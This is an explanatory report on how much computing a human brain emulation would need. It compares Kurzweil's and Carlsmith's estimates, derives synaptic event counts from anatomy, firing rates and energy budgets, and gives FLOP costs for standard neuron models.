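# How much computing a brain emulation needs, and why the figure exceeds the brain's own operation count

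## Three different quantities called the brain's computing power

Since at least the 1950s, scientists have tried to express the human brain's work in operations per second, usually to compare it with a computer. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave two such numbers in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that a computer performing 10^16 calculations per second could do everything a brain does, but that simulating the individual neurons, down to their component parts, would take about 10^19.

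The number 10^16 is a 1 followed by sixteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Kurzweil's figures are three orders of magnitude apart. That is a small gap for this subject. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. Some of this spread comes from ignorance about neurons, but much of it arises because authors measure different things and give them the same name.

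### Neurons, synapses and FLOP/s

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It has a cell body, a tree of branches (the dendrites) where most incoming signals arrive, and one long fibre, the axon, which carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. If incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

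The axon ends in many branches, and each branch meets another cell at a synapse. A spike arriving there can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, moving its voltage towards or away from its threshold. Modellers often summarise the expected size of this voltage change in a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, so a single spike in a neuron with ten thousand outgoing synapses causes ten thousand synaptic events.

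Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted 86.1 billion neurons in the adult male brain, give or take 8.1 billion, and about as many cells of other kinds. Carlsmith (2020) cites this count in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Synapses are harder to count, and estimates usually range from 10^14 to 10^15, or very roughly one thousand to twelve thousand per neuron.

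A computer's work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. For scale, Carlsmith put a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, at up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

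A machine also needs enough memory, and connections fast enough to move data to its processors. Carlsmith assumes that these and all other resources are adequate. Even if his figures are right, we can't conclude from them alone that any particular computer could do a brain's work.

### How Kurzweil reached his two figures

Kurzweil based his estimate of 10^16 calculations per second on programs that already did the job of some small part of the nervous system, such as detecting edges and motion in the retina or locating a sound. He scaled up the computation each one needed according to that part's share of the brain. The results fell between 10^14 and 10^15 calculations per second, and he raised them to 10^16 to be conservative. The programs did the same job as the neurons without copying them. He compared them with implanted devices that take over the pancreas's regulation of insulin. These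 devices measure glucose and release insulin, and their designers see no reason to model each islet cell.

His 10^19 came from anatomy. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, and a reset time of five milliseconds, after which a connection can act again. That allows 200 actions per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16, or about 10^16 synaptic transactions per second.

Kurzweil estimated from simulations of single neurons that each transaction takes about 10^3 calculations to model, because signals interact in complicated ways within the dendrites and other parts of the cell. Multiplying 10^16 by 10^3 gives 10^19, which he treated as an upper bound on what a computer might need to "upload" a particular person, including their knowledge, skills and personality.

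Kurzweil's argument uses the number 10^16 for two different quantities. The first is the computing power needed by software that can do what a brain can do, rounded up by a factor of ten or more. The second is a count of events in brain tissue, which is very high because it assumes that every synapse always works at its maximum rate. The two figures match only by a coincidence of rounding, so a reader can't use Kurzweil's 10^16 without knowing which quantity it refers to.

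His calculation in fact contains three quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | Kurzweil's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event count | Synaptic events in the whole brain per second | 10^16 |
| Task-matching compute | FLOP/s sufficient to perform the brain's tasks equally well, by any method | 10^14 to 10^15, raised to 10^16 |
| Emulation cost | FLOP/s needed to run, in real time, a model that reproduces the brain's internal cause and effect at a stated level of detail | 10^19 |

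The event count is a property of brain tissue that a biologist could in principle measure without considering computers. Carlsmith assumes neurons fire at rates far below Kurzweil's maximum, and his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives 10^13 to 10^15 events per second.

Task-matching compute is the number of FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the human brain can. Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, so how the computer gets from one to the other does not matter. His examples include reading the description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and gives less than a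 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10^21.

An amount of computing that is enough for a task may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river and studies an existing one. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but the bridge doesn't show how few a better builder would need. He also gives an example in which the brain's way of working is a terrible guide to the minimum. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which can each have up to ten decimal digits, takes a great many spikes when a person does it mentally but only one FLOP on a computer.

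An emulation detailed enough to behave as the brain does can also do the brain's tasks, so the compute it needs is an upper bound on the minimum those tasks require. The event count doesn't bound either of these amounts. Reproducing one synaptic event might take a thousand FLOP, as Kurzweil supposed. The brain might also spread a simple job over so many noisy, redundant neurons that a program could do the same job while skipping most of the events, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously.

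These quantities get confused because authors use one to estimate another. Carlsmith's preferred method for estimating task-matching compute starts from the event count and allows 1 to 100 FLOP per event, plus a separate allowance for computing whether each neuron fires. He means the result, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, as the amount of computing that would probably be enough for a machine, but it looks like a measurement of the brain because it is derived from biology.

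### Why every figure in FLOP/s is a translation

For a digital computer, "operations per second" has a settled meaning because engineers designed the machine around discrete operations. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains that any FLOP/s figure for the brain must involve some translation, because the brain was not designed that way and does no floating-point arithmetic. Brain activity has no marked boundaries between one operation and the next. It is also partly random, and what a neuron does can depend on the exact timing of a signal and on the chemicals around the cell.

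The synaptic event is the most popular choice of unit, but an author who adopts it still has to decide how much computation one event represents. Two of the estimates that Carlsmith collected show how much this decision affects the result. In 1996, Robert Freitas multiplied 10^10 neurons by 10^3 synapses each and ten firings per second, and counted each of the resulting 10^14 events per second as one bit. He then packed the bits into the 64-bit words of a supercomputer, which gave about 10^12 FLOP/s for the brain. In 1998, Nick Bostrom counted each signal as five bits and reported the total number of bits as operations, about 10^17 per second. Because Freitas in effect divided his events by 64 and Bostrom multiplied his by five, the conversion alone makes their estimates differ by a factor of 320. Their event counts differ by a further factor of 500. Carlsmith attributes the spread among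 estimates of this type mainly to differing synapse counts and firing rates. That is fair for the group as a whole, but in this pair the conversion matters nearly as much.

An estimate can also count events at a finer level than the synapse. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain between 10^15 and 10^17 operations per second, depending on which neural events are counted. It notes that including activity in the dendrites, and then the slower chemical signalling and the non-neuronal cells, raises the estimate by orders of magnitude. It uses 10^16 FLOP/s as a "brain-equivalent", a reference unit like horsepower, and does not claim that this much digital computing would reproduce a mind.

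Carlsmith is wary of the word "equivalent" for this reason. Suppose, he writes, that the old bridge is made of steel. How many bricks is it equivalent to? Bricks can certainly make a bridge, but the question has no answer until someone says what they want to know. He finds four things people might mean by the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain:

- the FLOP/s required to do its tasks, by whatever method;
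- the FLOP/s required to do them in a way that resembles the brain's way;
- the FLOP/s required by a system that some realistic training process or engineering effort could actually find;
- a figure that rests on some other analogy between brains and computers that people have built.

All four have problems. A resemblance requirement, for example, needs a non-arbitrary standard for how close the resemblance must be, and it is hard to see where that standard would come from.

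Citations do not always preserve such careful wording. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, credits Carlsmith with the estimate that the brain "does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s", although he had explicitly said that his 10^15 was not an estimate of what the brain does. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* cites the same number as the computing power needed to replicate brain-like competence in a brain-like way. This is closer to his text, where 10^15 is also his median guess for running one particular type of brain model.

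### Simulation and emulation

The third row of the table depends on what counts as reproducing the brain's internal cause and effect. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) takes the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that mimics another program or machine by reproducing its low-level functions. The paper uses "simulation" for mimicking outward results and "emulation" for mimicking the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

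They also give a formal version. Let the original system have a state x(t), which changes according to a rule f under inputs I and produces outputs through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system has state X(t), rule F and output function G. It simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition excludes a system whose outputs match only because someone picked a convenient G.

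Applied strictly, the definition is too demanding for a brain. In a chaotic system, two copies that start almost alike will drift apart, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite work in which a network of just three neurons became chaotic. They argue that real brains are noisy yet still have meaningful states, so if a model's errors were smaller than the brain's own noise, its behavior would be practically indistinguishable from one of the courses the original might have taken.

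*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts this framework and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

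Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary model a simulation, a word they use only for models that match a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. In this report, "simulation" has a wider meaning and covers any program that runs a model of neural tissue, faithful or not. An emulation is a simulation that behaves as the brain does for the same reasons.

Making a brain simulation larger does not make it an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on seven scales: accuracy of the wiring, share of the neurons included, variety of cell types, capacity for change, detail within each neuron, chemical modulation and resolution in time. A program with 86 billion simulated neurons and random connections would score well for neuron count but lowest for wiring, however much computing it used. They also set a minimum standard for calling something an emulation. They treat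 how faithful the emulation is as a separate question, which can be settled only by comparing its predictions with a living brain.

The amount of computing an emulation needs depends on which properties of the brain it has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a computer emulator reproduces the contents of the old machine's memory and the processor's effect on them, but leaves out the electronics, which would take a lot of computing to model and add little of interest. The right level of detail depends on the purpose. An emulator can use the host computer's processor to do arithmetic and get the correct result, but reproducing an analogue video effect may require a detailed simulation of the circuits.

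Nobody knows yet what level of detail a brain emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list as open questions whether a faithful emulation has to model individual molecules, and whether it needs glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones or the diffusion of signalling chemicals. Each level of detail therefore has its own computing requirement, and the requirements for the three levels that participants in the Oxford workshop found most plausible range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

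## Counting synaptic events from anatomy and firing rates

No instrument can record every synapse in a living brain at once, so researchers work out the event count from three averages:

event count = number of neurons × synapses per neuron × average firing rate

The firing rate is the number of spikes a neuron produces per second, in hertz (Hz). A neuron with 3,000 outgoing synapses that fires once every three seconds causes about 1,000 synaptic events per second. The low and high columns below use the ends of the ranges Carlsmith settled on, and the middle column uses values roughly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

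| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 Hz | 0.3 Hz | 1 Hz |
| Synaptic events per second | 9 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^14 |

This rounds to Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15. The neuron count hardly affects the result, since its stated error is only about 9% either way. Synapses per neuron and firing rate each change the result tenfold across the values in the table, but the firing rate could lie much further outside its range. With the other two inputs at their middle values, an average rate of 10 Hz gives 2.6 × 10^15 events per second, and the 200 Hz that Kurzweil assumed gives 5 × 10^16.

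The true count is a sum over individual neurons, k₁r₁ + k₂r₂ + …, where k is a neuron's number of outgoing synapses and r is its firing rate. The formula instead multiplies the averages, which gives the same answer only if well-connected neurons fire at the same average rate as the others. *Brain performance in TEPS* (AI Impacts, 2015) states this assumption and notes that AI Impacts had not checked it.

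### Cells and synapses

Azevedo and colleagues got their neuron count by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei. They stained the nuclei for a protein found in neurons, counted a sample under the microscope and scaled up. Neuroscientists widely accepted that glia outnumber neurons ten to one until methods like this one showed that the ratio is about one to one. Carlsmith takes this as a warning about how wrong a much-cited number in this field can be.

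Synapses are harder to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they are visible only under an electron microscope, and they begin to decay soon after death. Researchers count the synapses in very thin slices from small samples, calculate a density and multiply it by the volume of tissue. Any error in the density, including one caused by an unusual sample, therefore produces a proportional error in the total. AI Impacts uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses for the whole brain, which is in the lower part of the usual range.

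Average synapse counts per neuron can mislead because neurons differ so much. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80%, are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that makes up only a tenth of its mass. Most of these are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses each, so multiplying the synapse count of a typical neuron in the cerebral cortex by 86 billion gives too high a total. AI Impacts estimates that the average neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 connections, but this includes both incoming and outgoing synapses. Multiplying it by the number of neurons would count each synapse twice, so the event count needs half the AI Impacts figure.

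### Recorded firing rates

Neurons can fire very fast for short periods. Carlsmith cites recordings from slices of human cortex in which one class of cell had an average maximum rate of 338 Hz. But neurons in living animals usually fire at 0.01 to 10 Hz. The rodent recordings cited in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* range from 0.15 to 16 Hz, with means of 1.5 to 4 Hz. The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10 Hz.

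Averages from these recordings are probably too high. An electrode detects a neuron by its spikes, so it misses cells that stay quiet throughout the experiment. Shoham and colleagues argued in 2005 that researchers may be missing large populations of nearly silent neurons, which on one estimate make up more than 90% of the cat's primary visual cortex. If an electrode picks up ten cells firing at 4 Hz and misses ninety that almost never fire, the true average is about 0.4 Hz, a tenth of the recorded average.

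### Firing rates inferred from energy

A second kind of evidence, the brain's energy supply, doesn't depend on which cells an electrode happens to detect. After each spike, the cell's pumps use ATP, the molecule that fuels cells, to move sodium back out and potassium back in. Synaptic events also use ATP, so the brain's fuel supply limits how often its neurons can fire on average.

*Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* uses an equation that puts this in a simple form:

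glucose use = a₀ + a₁r + bρf

Here a₀ is the cost of keeping cells at rest, a₁r is the cost of firing at rate r, and bρf is the cost of synaptic transmission, where ρ is the density of synapses and f the rate at which spikes reach them. If neurons on average receive spikes at each synapse as often as they send them, f equals r, and the equation rearranges to:

r = (glucose use − a₀) / (a₁ + bρ)

Estimating the firing rate requires a measurement of the brain's fuel use and estimates of how much energy it would use without spiking and how much each spike adds, including the synaptic events it causes.

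In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain* (2001), David Attwell and Simon Laughlin calculated the energy use of rat cortex by adding up the ATP that each process would need, assuming an average firing rate of 4 Hz. According to the review *Synapses*, spikes used 47% of the total, currents in the receiving neurons 34%, and resting potentials 13%. The remaining 6% went to recycling transmitter and to calcium flows on the sending side of the synapse.

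Peter Lennie (2003) used the energy available to the human cortex to estimate the average firing rate it could support. He got 0.16 Hz, or about one spike per neuron every six seconds. When he chose parameters that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, he still got only 0.94 Hz. He calculated that an average of 1.8 Hz would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 Hz would use more than the whole body does.

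Later work has changed the energy figures behind these estimates. Attwell and Laughlin had extrapolated from the squid giant axon, where sodium and potassium channels are open together for longer than in vertebrate axons, so much more sodium enters than a spike needs. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts sodium entry during a spike at only 25% above the theoretical minimum. The older estimate, which *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* still uses, was 3.84 × 10^8 molecules of ATP per spike, most of it for carrying the spike along the axon. Howarth and colleagues revised this to about 1.19 × 10^8.

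If spikes use less energy, the same energy budget allows a higher firing rate, but synaptic events seem to use more energy than estimated, which would have the opposite effect. The review *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that Attwell and Laughlin, as well as Lennie, underestimated this energy because they assumed too low a probability that a spike releases any transmitter. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* reports a later budget by Harris and colleagues, also at 4 Hz, in which currents in the receiving neurons take about 50% of the energy and spikes take 22%.

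We can roughly estimate how much these corrections matter. In the 2001 budget, if each spike used 3.84 × 10^8 ATP and spikes took 47% of the energy, then the 34% for receiving currents comes to about 2.8 × 10^8 ATP per spike, for a total of 6.6 × 10^8. With the revised rodent figures, the spike uses 1.2 × 10^8 and the receiving currents again use about 2.8 × 10^8, for a total of 4.0 × 10^8. The same energy would then support about 1.7 times as many spikes. If that ratio held for the human cortex, Lennie's 0.16 Hz would become about 0.27 Hz. Even if the total fell by the same factor as the energy for the spike itself, the rate would be only about 0.5 Hz.

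The share of energy available for signalling is also uncertain, but the estimates differ by only a factor of about 1.5, which is too little to change the conclusion. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) estimates that only about half of the energy is directly related to information processing, whereas *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives nearly 75% for grey matter.

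A comparison between species gives a better reason to doubt the very low rates. Herculano-Houzel (2011) found in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If human neurons have about as much energy available as rodent neurons, and rodent neurons really average 1.5 to 4 Hz, then human neurons would average 0.16 Hz only if each spike used roughly 9 to 25 times as much energy as a rodent spike. Longer axons and more synapses could explain some of that difference. For the rest, either Lennie's figure is too low or the rodent recordings overrepresent active cells, and probably both are true to some extent.

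Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy evidence and uses 0.1 to 1 Hz, while AI Impacts uses 0.1 to 2 Hz. The upper limit of 1 Hz looks slightly low given the mean rates in rodents, but an average of 10 Hz would require Lennie's estimate to be wrong by one to two orders of magnitude. Every synaptic event uses energy, so under the same energy limit a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron can sustain fewer spikes than one with 1,000. The high synapse count and the high firing rate may therefore not be possible together.

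### Why older counts came out too high

Many earlier authors assumed that the average neuron fires at 100 Hz or more. Kurzweil used a maximum rate of 200 Hz instead of an average, and Bostrom used 100 Hz. On Lennie's figures, even an average of 13 Hz would take more energy than the entire body uses.

If we replace these rates with 1 Hz and keep the other inputs, Kurzweil's count falls from 2 × 10^16 to 10^14 events per second, and the count implied by Bostrom's inputs falls from 5 × 10^16 to 5 × 10^14. Both are then within Carlsmith's range, so most of the apparent disagreement between the older counts and the newer one comes from the assumed firing rate.

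Some authors used lower rates or avoided the problem. In 1989 Ralph Merkle estimated the energy needed to send a spike a given distance and the number of synapses along that distance. From these he calculated about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second without needing a separate firing rate. Martins and colleagues (2012) treated neurons separately by type and region and got 4.3 × 10^15. Both estimates are a few times higher than Carlsmith's upper figure, so I would not treat 10^15 as a firm ceiling.

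### From events to FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls his approach the mechanistic method. He estimates how much arithmetic a model would need to reproduce each kind of signal that passes between cells, then adds up the results. The arithmetic for synaptic transmission and learning scales with the number of synaptic events. The arithmetic for firing decisions, which determine whether each neuron spikes, scales with the number of neurons, which he rounds to 10^11.

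| Component | Units counted | FLOPs allowed | Result in FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synaptic transmission | 10^13 to 10^15 events per second | 1 to 100 per event | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Firing decisions | 10^11 neurons | 100 to 1,000,000 per neuron per second | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Learning | 10^13 to 10^15 events per second | less than 1 to 100 per event | below 10^13 to 10^17 |

The allowance of 1 FLOP per event covers adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks use two FLOPs per input, one to multiply it by a weight and one to add the result, but their inputs correspond to firing rates, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. That suggests fewer than two FLOPs per spike. The addition also doesn't have to be very precise. Published estimates put the information in a synapse's strength at around five bits or less, and the usable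 resolution of a neuron's voltage at six or seven bits, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, compared with the 32-bit numbers used in a standard FLOP.

Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100 FLOPs per spike covers processes that the single addition omits. The channels that open at a synapse take time to close, so the current through them changes over time. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who works on brain-like circuits, budgeted 40 FLOPs per spike for this. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the effect with little computation or ignore it. The other 60 FLOPs cover whatever else he may have missed, including the randomness of transmitter release.

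Firing decisions can take as much computation as synaptic events, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of thousands. A neuron model usually recalculates its voltage at every time step, a slice of simulated time that is often a millisecond or less, whether or not a spike arrives. That means a thousand or more updates per second, compared with an average of one spike per second or fewer. Carlsmith assumes a very simple threshold function run every 10 milliseconds for his low figure, and a classic model of the cell's ion channels run every 0.1 milliseconds for his high figure. He thinks the high figure is more than the brain's tasks require. The computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested to him that a program might be able to collect a neuron's inputs over many time steps and then calculate its output for the whole period at once, which would reduce the computation further.

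Carlsmith had less evidence for estimating the computation needed for learning, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. He relies partly on how slowly some changes happen. Over two weeks, adult mice gained and lost only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where many synapses form. Changes that rare would add little computation even if each one took a lot of arithmetic. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on its two sides need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. The standard method of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. More elaborate models, which give each synapse several interacting variables, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30, though he is very unsure of this figure. Several experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, while others thought much higher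 numbers were possible.

Carlsmith's best guess is that other kinds of signalling, such as those involving glia, add little to the total. The three components add up to between 3 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he gives the range as 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs are too rough to justify the 3.

The three components don't corroborate each other, even though they give nearly the same range, because Carlsmith did not derive them independently. He acknowledges that he began with 1 FLOP per event and then observed that another factor of 10 to 100 would cover various complications. Of the four orders of magnitude between his low and high totals for synaptic transmission, two come from uncertainty about the number of events and two from the choice of how much arithmetic to allow for each. Better anatomy and better recordings could reduce only the uncertainty about the number of events.

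### The same count as a communication benchmark

AI Impacts used the event count to compare brains with computers on communication instead of arithmetic. Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, is a benchmark for supercomputers. The computer searches a very large random network of points joined by links, called edges, and its score is the number of edges it follows per second. If neurons are the points and synapses the edges, then each synaptic event counts as one traversal:

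1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 Hz = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The brain's score in traversed edges per second (TEPS) is the same quantity as its synaptic event count. When AI Impacts made the comparison, the best supercomputer score was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the low end of the brain's range.

The comparison assumes that following an edge is equivalent to delivering a spike, which may be wrong if the exact timing of a spike carries extra information. The networks also differ, since the benchmark's largest had about twenty times as many points as the brain has neurons, but only 32 edges per point, compared with thousands of connections per neuron. AI Impacts expected these differences to matter little, and regarded the TEPS figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate the brain's connections and firing.

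AI Impacts (2015) also converted the result to FLOPS. In a small number of computers, the two measures rose together, at about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOPS. Applied to the brain, this gave 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOPS. (The rounded ratio gives slightly more, about 1.1 to 38 × 10^16.)

The conversion to FLOPS is much less well supported than the count. It assigns nearly 600 FLOPs to each synaptic event, several times Carlsmith's upper allowance, and nothing about synapses supports that number. The number reflects the ratio of arithmetic to communication that engineers had built into a few supercomputers. Manufacturers had made arithmetic much faster than data movement, which is why the benchmark was created. If they shifted the balance further toward arithmetic, the brain's estimated FLOPS would rise even though the brain had not changed. AI Impacts acknowledged that it had not investigated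 whether brains have a similar ratio.

### What the count assumes

All of these figures assume that synaptic events are the right thing to count. Synaptic events measure traffic between neurons, and limited traffic doesn't limit how much computation a neuron does between receiving a message and sending one. Carlsmith illustrates this with RSA-240, a number that takes only about 800 bits to write down but took about 900 years of processor time to factor. By comparison, he roughly estimates that a neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. Neurons don't seem to be factoring large numbers, but the example shows that inferring little computation from few messages requires a further premise about what neurons do.

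The synaptic event could also be too small a unit. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If the rest of the brain responds only to those dimensions, a model could track them directly and ignore most of the individual events.

The conversion to FLOP/s also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. This does not hold for a time-driven program, which recalculates every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so even 1 FLOP per update reaches or exceeds the top of Carlsmith's range. An event-driven program recalculates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) built a large cortical simulation that updated neurons at every step but synapses only on events, so this reduction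 in computation is achievable in practice for at least some models.

Some biological connections don't fit the event-driven scheme. The retina's roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells never spike. They release transmitter continuously, in amounts that vary with their voltage, so counting spikes would miss their activity. Some neurons also have electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith suggested modelling these as connections that update at every time step. With millisecond steps and an average firing rate of 1 Hz, electrical synapses would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical ones to avoid dominating the computation.

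For ordinary chemical synapses, the saving in computation depends on what happens between spikes. If a synapse's internal variables decay along a known curve, a program can calculate the whole silent interval in one step when the next spike arrives. If they keep interacting with other processes in the cell, the program has to follow them step by step, and the operation count rises back towards the time-driven figure.

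## Counting the operations in neuron and synapse equations

A neuron model is a set of equations for how fast a few quantities change, mainly the voltage across the cell's membrane. A digital computer can't follow continuous change, so it advances in time steps. At each step, it calculates how fast each quantity is changing, multiplies that rate by the length of the step and adds the result to the old value. This is called the forward Euler method. The number of operations per simulated second is the number in one step times the number of steps per simulated second.

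A simulation's time step has to be short enough to capture the fastest process that matters. Sandberg and Bostrom note that ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, and they think it prudent to assume that capturing spike timing takes a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. Many simulations use a step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per simulated second.

### Three models of a single neuron

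The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, joined to a resistor, which lets the charge leak away:

τ dV/dt = RI − V

V is the voltage measured from its resting level, dV/dt is its rate of change, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage forgets past input. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V to rest. With a step of length dt, the Euler method turns the equation into an update rule:

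V_new = V + (dt/τ)(RI − V)

Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, V is 10 millivolts, and the current would eventually bring V to 20 millivolts, so RI = 20. A step of 0.1 milliseconds adds (0.1/20) × (20 − 10) = 0.05 millivolts, and V becomes 10.05.

The program can calculate dt/τ once, in advance. Each step then takes two multiplications, a subtraction and an addition, or four FLOPs, plus a comparison with the threshold. Izhikevich (2004) also counted four in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* and assumed one step per millisecond. Ten steps per millisecond take 40 FLOPs. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond for this model, which matches those two step lengths.

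Operation counts vary a little with how the programmer writes the equation. *Evolving spiking neural networks* puts one step of this model at about seven FLOPs. The equation can also be solved exactly from one step to the next if the current stays constant between them, as Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) explain for a wide class of integrate-and-fire models. The exact rule multiplies the difference between V and RI by a fixed number, so it takes no more arithmetic than Euler's method. Some error remains because a spike that occurs between two steps has to be assigned to one of them.

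Izhikevich thought this model one of the worst to use in simulations. He listed 20 kinds of behaviour that real neurons show, such as firing in bursts, slowing down under steady input, or firing when inhibition ends. The leaky integrate-and-fire model can reproduce only three. He recommended a model he had published the year before, which adds a second variable:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

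du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the membrane voltage in millivolts, and u is a slower recovery variable that pulls v back down. When v reaches 30, the program resets it to c and increases u by d. A modeller can obtain all 20 behaviours by adjusting a, b, c and d. Izhikevich counted 13 FLOPs per step, again with one step per millisecond.

Neither model represents the channels that produce a spike. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that do in 1952, after experiments on the giant axon of the squid:

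C dV/dt = I − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance. The three terms after I are currents of potassium, sodium and other ions. Each has a maximum conductance g and a voltage E at which the current reverses. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, such as dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close. These rates depend on the voltage through exponential functions. The equations themselves produce the spike, so the program needs no reset rule.

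Each time step requires six exponentials, because each of the three gating variables has two rates. Izhikevich allowed ten operations per exponential and counted 120 FLOPs per step, so the exponentials make up half the operations. He used a step of 0.1 milliseconds because the simulation has to trace the shape of each spike. One millisecond therefore takes 1,200 FLOPs. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, calculating a spike in 1952 took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator.

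| Model | Variables | FLOPs per step | Izhikevich's step | FLOPs per simulated millisecond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 4 | 1 ms | 4 |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 13 | 1 ms | 13 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 4 | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,200 |

### Why the published costs disagree

By Izhikevich's figures, the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 90 times as much computation as his own. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, found the two comparable. They solved both models and the leaky integrate-and-fire model with three numerical methods, determined how short the time steps had to be for an accurate solution, and worked out the computation required at those steps. Only the leaky integrate-and-fire model still needed clearly less. Zanichelli and colleagues, who draw on both papers, give 10 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond for the Izhikevich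 model "if run coarsely", but hundreds or thousands at higher accuracy. For Hodgkin-Huxley they give a few hundred to well over a thousand.

The disagreement comes mainly from the length of the time step. At 13 FLOPs per step, the Izhikevich model needs 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond with a 1-millisecond step, 130 with a 0.1-millisecond step and 1,300 with a 0.01-millisecond step. The last number is slightly higher than Izhikevich's figure for the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

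*How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2017) explains why a model with simpler equations can need shorter time steps. In the Izhikevich model, the voltage rises more and more steeply until the program resets it. If the reset comes slightly late, both the voltage and the recovery variable are wrong, and the recovery variable carries the error into the next spike. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no reset, so they avoid this error.

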